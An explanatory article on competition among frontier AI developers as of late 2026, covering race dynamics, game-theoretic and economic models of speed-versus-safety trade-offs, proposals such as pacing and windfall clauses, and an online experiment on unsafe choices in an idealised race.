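# Competition among AI developers: how companies see their rivals, why they race, and what it does to safety

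## What an AI race is and who is in it

An AI race is a contest between companies, or between countries, to build more capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does. People often use the phrase for ordinary business rivalry, which mostly leaves customers better off. Researchers who worry about AI use it more narrowly, for a situation in which each developer moves faster or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. They call this race dynamics. A company in that situation may release a system that its own staff would have liked to test for longer, even if nobody there is reckless or greedy.

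The competitors are frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of data. The best ones write software and carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

### What turns competition into a race

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, describes a technological race as a contest in which coming first brings the largest reward, coming second a smaller one, and so on. The leader can benefit from keeping its methods secret, from customers' reluctance to switch, and from getting scarce engineers, data and computer chips before its rivals. The hoped-for reward is even larger in AI because several developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma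 in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. It cites estimates that put the economic rewards of AI as high as 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide.

A race for a big prize is dangerous only if speed competes with safety for the same money and time, and if some of the harm from going too fast falls on people outside the company and its customers. AI meets the first condition, because testing a model, studying its likely effects and holding back its release until the results are in all take time that a developer could spend on the next model. The second condition matters because a company has less reason to prevent harm that others will bear. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which recalled over 8,000 vehicles in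 2018 for a possible brake fault. The fault put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as Volkswagen's customers.

Developers also have to guess what their rivals are doing, because none can see exactly how much testing a rival does or how close its next model is. If a developer guesses that a rival is cutting corners, it has a reason to cut some too. This is how a race to the bottom starts, in which competition leads every developer to spend less on safety than it would if all of them had to spend more. When one company trims its testing and gains ground, the others expect to finish lower, so they trim theirs. They end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier products. In the worst case that Askell and colleagues consider, developers cut safety so much that even winning is barely worthwhile.

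Competition may not lead AI developers to neglect safety. Economists who study product safety generally accept that markets push companies towards safe products, because buyers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for it, accidents ruin reputations, and injured people sue. Drug companies are under great pressure to reach the market early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability, and the preference of doctors and patients for proven medicines. Being first may also not be the best position. A company that arrives late can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want, and see what regulators decide, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true in AI, speed matters less and companies are under less pressure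 to cut corners.

The sceptics are probably right about much of what AI companies sell. A business that pays for a coding assistant notices when the code does not work, and can switch to another. The argument gets weaker as the harm gets rarer, larger or further from the customer. Buyers cannot inspect a model for hidden faults, and even its developers struggle to do so. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and a lawsuit cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay. Grey and Segerie also found in September 2025 that AI was short of the approval rules and settled liability that hold drug makers to a minimum standard. So a company can face strong market pressure to make its products reliable but very little to guard against a disaster.

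### The developers in December 2026

A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer. People usually measure it in months or in points on a capability index, which statistically combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such index. The main developers compare as follows on that index and a few other measures.

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in front. Its Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported.
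- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held the previous record of 169 with GPT-6 Astra.
- Google reached 166 with Gemini 4 Argon in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as its closest approach to the front since February.
- SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's developer. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists it under its older name, xAI, as one of the top four American companies, with the three above.
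- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds models of its own but does not make Martin's four.
- The leading Chinese laboratories, among them DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, trail the American ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls theirs a heavily open-weight ecosystem, meaning that many of them publish their trained models for anyone to download and run.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight models match the cybersecurity abilities of the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. The United States has a wide lead over China in computing power, having received about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 while China received about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese developers have still overtaken particular American models before. In *The State of AI Report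 2026*, an annual review by an investor who grades past predictions, Benaich (2026) counts DeepSeek-R1 as having surpassed OpenAI's o1.

Even the order at the top depends on the task, so two companies can each believe, with some reason, that they are behind. An earlier calculation on the same index, in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's model a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 167.

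Developers are more tempted to rush when their rivals are close. A developer with a long lead can use some of it for testing, while one that is a few weeks ahead may lose first place by doing so. It is also unclear whether the race has an end. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, the first company to reach it might pull ahead permanently. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody wins for good. Companies would still have an incentive to hurry in that case, at least while the gaps between them are small.

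### Two developers, two choices

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when beliefs about rivals matter. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful, which means doing the full testing and accepting the delay, or to race. Each developer scores the four possible results from 1 to 4, with 4 the best. If one races while the other is careful, the racer gets 4 because it wins easily, and the careful developer gets 1. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, since neither gains on the other and both products are riskier. The table lists A's score first.

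| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by being careful, so A races. If A expects B to race, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by being careful, so A still races. B reasons the same way, so they earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other.

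The game changes if the payoff for racing against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. It might fall because a regulator fines the company that rushed, or because the rushed system is so likely to go badly wrong that getting it first is worth less. Developer A now does better to be careful if it expects B to be careful (3 against 2.5), but still does better to race if it expects B to race (2 against 1). There are two stable outcomes, one in which both are careful and one in which both race, and both developers prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

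The difference shows up when A is unsure whether B will be careful. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's expected score from being careful is 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected score from racing is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Racing is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will be careful.

In the stag hunt, if p is the probability a developer assigns to its rival's restraint, racing has an expected payoff of 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Care has a higher expected payoff once p rises above two-thirds. So a developer that is 60% confident in its rival's restraint races, and one that is 70% confident holds back, although they differ only in that belief. A false report that a rival has dropped its safety tests could therefore start a race.

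Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation easier. Four of them correspond to changes in the payoffs, and any one of these changes would lower the threshold from two-thirds to one-half: more to gain from mutual care (raising the 3 to 3.5), less to lose by being careful alone (raising the 1 to 1.5), less to gain by exploiting a careful rival (lowering the 2.5 to 2), and a worse result if everyone races (lowering the 2 to 1.5). The fifth factor is trust, which is p itself.

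Martin thinks the AI companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". That description fits a stag hunt better, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a company does better by racing even when it is sure its rival will hold back, so assurance would be useless. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states a trust dilemma and reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of it.

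Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how likely, and how bad, the players think a disaster would be. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, a philosophy teacher calculated when one game becomes the other. If losing control of the winning system would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10%. A commenter objected that someone who hopes advanced AI will save them from dying of old age may value winning far more than that. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the change would come only at 50%. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, is more doubtful about racing and argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. In the table, that would mean also scoring mutual racing below the 1 for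 being careful alone. Care would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so racing would be a mistake.

More detailed models include some of what the table leaves out. Real developers choose among many levels of caution, and may do too little on safety without realising it. They also compete again with every new release, so each can punish a rival that cheats. Askell and colleagues think single-round games like this one tend to be too pessimistic because they leave out this repeated competition.

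Two ideas from the developers themselves would change the payoffs. One, the race to the top, is the hope that a developer's good safety practice will lead rivals to copy it, through customers, recruits and reputation. Its main advocate is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then almost always took more interest in it. If so, the payoff for being careful alone is higher than 1. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he admits that the method works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

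Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026) proposed it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of rival laboratories soon agreed in principle. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a version proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which developers adopt common limits on measures of their models, and none crosses a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Such a promise helps only if others believe it, so Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company and check that it is being kept. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is asking everyone to slow down while it is winning and about to sell shares to the public. A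 rival that shares this suspicion will think Anthropic is unlikely to hold back, even if Anthropic is sincere.

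## Formal models of how competition changes safety choices

The two-developer table leaves out head starts and degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both in a short model that several later papers extend or dispute.

### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so raising its safety level lowers its score by an equal amount. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner's AI is used.

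In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

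Suppose every team can see every other team's capability. The danger then depends on the gap between the top two, the lead, written Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work safely with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works safely with probability s, and the runner-up values that at 1 − e. Cutting corners therefore pays for the runner-up if

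s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. If it chooses a higher level, the runner-up will choose a lower one and overtake it. If it chooses a lower level, it takes a risk it didn't need to take to win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up would have to drop every precaution just to tie. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The runner-up could still win by choosing 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. But it gets the same payoff by letting the leader win, because a 0.4 chance of an outcome worth 0.5 is also worth 0.2. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead would.

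The formula assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the same lead would allow twice as much safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Sharing the prize is another way to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to companies that can promise in advance to give away part of an exceptionally large profit. Suppose, in the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that the winner has promised a quarter of the prize to the loser. The same calculation then gives a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.2. The leader gains too, since a 0.3 chance of three-quarters of the prize is worth more than a 0.2 chance of all of it.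 If the two agreed to split the prize equally, and the runner-up believed that the winner would pay, the runner-up would have no reason to undercut the leader on safety.

### Why it can be safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning. The table shows the chance of disaster in three cases, calculated from their formulas.

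| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all three rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's strength. A team in that position cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and it would bear the extra risk whenever it won. The possible gain from cutting safety and the extra risk balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. In the first row, this level is 1, or complete safety.

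A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. But a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when μ is high. When every team's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Two strong teams are closely matched much more often than all the teams are weak, so making capabilities public makes the race in the first row more dangerous.

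The second row shows the opposite. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that can see it is at least 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety, but one that knows only its own capability has to allow for a rival being close behind.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI research as close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route led there. That description fits 2026 less well, because developers can now compare their released models on public tests.

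When capabilities are public, adding teams always increases the danger because the average gap between the top two shrinks. With μ at 1, that gap averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. Adding teams also increases the danger when teams have no information about capabilities. If teams know only their own capability, though, extra rivals can lower the danger when skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

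### What changes when luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score wins however small the margin. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade between safety and speed but let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states compete for a powerful military technology. If their scores after paying for safety are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

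exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues studied the limit as m goes to infinity, where the state with the better score always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a precaution improves a state's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is high when a new technology improves on an old one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. By that reasoning, a race to scale up a known method is more dangerous than a search for a new one.

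Their model also leads to a different conclusion about information. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut safety drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Their example of a race that ignorance made worse is the race for the atomic bomb. As can happen in the stag hunt, people hurried because of a false belief about a rival. American officials did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

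Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's precautions affect the danger, as they might if the loser had already put a less advanced version into use. The more the loser's precautions matter, the riskier the race becomes, because safety is then a public good. A state that takes precautions slows itself down, but both states benefit, so each is tempted to leave precautions to the other.

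### Leaders and laggards

The formula Δ/e implies that a race is most dangerous when it is close, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wide gap can be more dangerous if the laggard can still take a large risk to try to win. In this model, two states learn about a technology over many rounds. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Waiting lets a state deploy more safely later, but its rival may win in the meantime.

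The paper compares the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. The danger comes from a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cheating. In the model, a state is in this position when enmity is high and its less advanced technology still works fairly well. The laggard then deploys a version it does not understand, and the leader may take more risks in response. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up.

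The two models differ because the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows exactly what winning would take and stays out if it isn't worth it. The leader can therefore choose a safety level that keeps the runner-up out. In the later model, a laggard can win by luck, and the leader cannot remove that chance by being slightly faster. So a long lead makes a race safe only if the developer in second place has accepted its position or has too little technology to gamble with.

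Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and the risk from the most powerful version varies. If that risk is below about 17% per attempt, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and the two deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each use of the most powerful version safer but encourage both states to deploy it. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both states are deploying the most powerful version, any further improvement in its safety reduces the total danger.

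These figures describe the safest equilibrium available in each case, so they assume that the states manage to settle on it.

### Racing towards an outcome that every firm expects to be bad

Many people who run AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic, yet they are spending billions of dollars to build it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that a firm could do both in good faith.

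Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the probability that AGI brings an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays its arrival. If a fixed pool of money and computing power is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

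Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as their number stays below a critical market size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a simplified example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, while every firm loses 100 in a disaster. The chance of disaster is 20%, and every firm is equally likely to win. With two firms, each has an 80% chance of a safe outcome and wins half the time, for an expected gain of 40. The 20% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 20, so each firm expects to gain 20 overall. With four firms, each expects to gain nothing, and with five, each expects to lose 4.

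A fifth firm would still not quit. If it quit while the other four carried on at the same risk, it would still face a 20% chance of disaster but have no chance of the prize, so its expected loss would rise from 4 to 20. All five would be better off if nobody raced, but none gains by quitting alone. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms stay in the race "because other firms are racing." The example keeps the risk at 20% however many firms there are, but in the paper the risk grows with the number of firms, which makes crowded races even worse.

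*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, the mathematics investors use to value the option of waiting. Under conditions it calls the "suicide region," firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The threat of a shared catastrophe does not deter them, because a firm that waits is exposed to it anyway. According to the paper, making firms legally liable for harm can deter them even when the worst outcome is existential. The same failure of control could also cause smaller disasters, and a court could make a surviving company pay for those.

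If every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of doom falls only when the number of firms is below the critical market size. Above that size, the risk rises. The likely reason is that a firm choosing between speed and safety compares winning now with staying in the race, and more resources for everyone bring the end of the race closer. When there are few firms, each expects the race to end well, so staying in becomes more attractive. The firm then has less need to win immediately and can spend more on safety. In a crowded race, each firm expects a bad end, so staying in becomes less attractive and the firm has more reason to try to win at once.

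Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Whether today's few leading developers are above or below the critical size depends on how likely they think a disaster is and how much they want to win, and they disagree about both.

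In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that promised more safety than Δ/e would lose to a less careful runner-up. But in the newer model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly causes its rivals to slow down too, which may leave everyone better off. The slower firm is less likely to win soon and less likely to cause a disaster if it wins, so its rivals have less reason to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. A cautious government project could similarly reduce the pressure to hurry, even though it would add a competitor.

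### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which appeared a year before that paper and shares an author with it, reaches the opposite result about the number of firms. In its model, two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes everyone less reckless, but a single developer is still safer than any group.

In this earlier model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a player that loosens them past an unknown limit causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. In a numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. With a moderate advantage from stronger technology, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players and 4.5%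 with five. If the advantage is ten times as decisive, the chances are 42% and 32%. These figures assume that players settle on the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because one player's caution doesn't reduce the risk if the others show none.

The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can, so a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. With ten equal teams, that happens one time in ten. The more rivals a team has, the less of the risk from its own carelessness it bears. In Polborn's model, a careless player can cause a catastrophe whether or not it would have won, so it always bears the full risk. The benefit of being slightly more reckless also shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a small improvement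 is less likely to beat all of them. For N players, that benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

Each assumption fits a different danger. If the main threat is the first system to become powerful enough to escape control, the winner's precautions matter most, and fewer developers are probably safer. Polborn's model fits better if any company near the front could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In both models, a single careful developer is safer than a race. The models differ on whether mergers that take an industry from five companies to two make it safer, so anyone arguing for consolidation has to specify which danger it is meant to prevent.

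Polborn also finds that the player who values winning most determines how safe the equilibrium can be. If that player would loosen its restrictions, the others loosen theirs too, because they gain nothing by being stricter. Persuading most developers to be careful may therefore achieve little if the one that most wants to win does not change.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In all the models of companies so far, except the one based on the option of waiting, firms set their safety policy once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other while they advance a dangerous technology, until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the technology is so risky that a firm left developing alone would prefer to stop. Each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will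 stop too.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the limit can disappear. A firm that stops loses ground while its rival unknowingly keeps going, so there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the firms trust each other moderately, they may stop immediately or race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster detection does not always help. A firm that stops first loses less ground, but each firm is also more tempted to wait until the other has visibly stopped.

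A month later, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the same economists let firms slow down and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the fastest speed at which capabilities can grow. There is no risk while both firms pace themselves, keeping capabilities at or below the level that safety research has reached. Racing beyond that level exposes both firms to a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they do not both race forever, and pacing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in the stag hunt.

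Two evenly matched firms do better by pacing than by racing when the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up by pacing. If profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, pacing gives up about 5 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile for both if racing carries a yearly risk above roughly 5%. Each firm still has to resist pulling ahead while the other paces, but fear that its rival will respond by racing can be enough to stop it, even without a formal agreement. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. However, in a version where risk rises steadily with the gap between development and safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

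Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them. A longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder. They conclude that developers should be open about what their internal models can do, whereas Armstrong and colleagues thought that rivals with high capability or strong enmity might be safer keeping such knowledge secret. In Armstrong's 2013 model, a team makes its only decision after learning how strong its rivals are, so it cannot punish a breach later. Firms that compete repeatedly can punish a breach, but only if they see what their rivals are doing.

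## What people do in experimental races

In equilibrium models, developers work out their best choices and expect their rivals to do the same. Real people may not, so a few researchers have set up small races to see how people behave. The most detailed experiment builds on a model from Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), in which players tend to copy whatever is working for others and never calculate their best choices.

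### The idealised race

Two developers race to finish a project of W steps. In each round, each chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs c and moves the project forward one step. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. The developers share an income, b, from their products in every round. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they finish together.

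A developer that always chooses unsafe development has a probability r of losing everything it has earned in a disaster. One that chooses it half the time runs half that risk. Unsafe work may also be discovered in any round, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players with three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Players compare average earnings per round, so finishing early helps a strategy. When the prize is large and close, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when r is above 1 − 1/s, but safe strategies take over the population only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). The paper calls the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where unsafe play prevails even though safety is best for all.

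In the paper's example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, so the dilemma zone covers disaster risks from 33% to 78%. The prize is 10,000 and the project takes 100 safe rounds. Ignoring the small income from products, two safe developers average 50 a round each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and would average 75 each, but a 60% risk of disaster cuts that to 30, so both would do better if both were safe. But when an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize and averages 60 a round after accounting for the risk, while the safe one gets nothing. If half the population is safe and half unsafe, the safe players average 25 and the unsafe ones 45, so unsafe play spreads. At a 90% risk, the unsafe average drops to about 11, and safe play spreads instead.

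Copying a rival's unsafe move doesn't help much here, because playing safe in the first round is enough to lose the race. Extra competitors widen the dilemma zone, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones to the prize.

Han and colleagues think regulators should leave developers alone below the dilemma zone, because speed is worth the risk there. When the prize is a long way off, they also find cases in which developers are too careful and regulators should encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so a race that looks harmless on that measure could still be bad for people outside it.

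### Testing the model with real players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the model into an online game. Between June 2024 and July 2025, the researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The players' average age was 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Each was paid £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

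Players competed in pairs, each playing a company in a race for "technological supremacy". A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which was split if the players tied. Both players also earned about 1p to 5p a round, with more for unsafe choices. After every round they could see each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress.

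Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum chance that differed between groups. The table shows what people did from the second round on, alongside the expected earnings of two pairs that made the same choices every round. Those earnings are calculated from the paper's payoffs.

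| Maximum risk of setback | Players analysed | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | £1.18 | 54p | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | £1.18 | 14p | 56% |

With these payoffs and only the two unvarying strategies, the test that gave the upper threshold in the original model predicts that safe play takes over once the maximum risk passes about 66%. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% should therefore have been more careful than those facing 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han registered that prediction before collecting the data, but the two groups behaved almost identically. Each player's appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice among six gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

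The choices of players in the 90% group were more reasonable than they appear in the table. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move and then plays safe wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, this strategy carries a 10% risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous group, and has an expected value of about £1.99. Players are therefore tempted to be slightly less safe than their rivals, which causes problems when both do it.

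The difference between the 10% group and the others is hard to interpret. It is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

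### Copying a rival and catching up

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices. The rival's last move was the best predictor they found of a player's next move. In their simpler analysis, a player who would otherwise have made an unsafe move half the time made one about 70% of the time after seeing the rival make one. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this effect was weaker.

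It is less certain how much of this is copying. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others overall, which would make each player's choices seem to follow the other's. The preregistered analysis allows for this by giving each pair its own general tendency. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high in the preregistered one, where the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The preregistered analysis may be too strict, however, since one player's early unsafe move could have made the pair reckless.

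The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being a full step further behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from, say, 50% to 57%. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han do cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning, so the idea has support beyond this game.

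The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra pennies or curiosity about the riskier button.

To explain the results, the researchers added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. If players in this larger model reliably imitate successful players, always-unsafe play dominates when the maximum risk is below 20%, the new strategy dominates from 20% to 60%, and conditionally safe play dominates above 60%. Conditionally safe players do well at high risk because they stay half a step behind an unsafe rival to the end, and the loser can't suffer a setback.

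That version predicts almost no unsafe play at a 90% risk, where real players were unsafe 56% of the time. The model reproduces the data only with a lot of noise, when players imitate success weakly and try a random strategy 5% of the time. A population that used all four strategies equally often would be unsafe half the time, so getting close to 56% or 64% is only weak evidence for the model. The best reason to believe that players use the copying strategies is that people use similar ones in many other repeated games.

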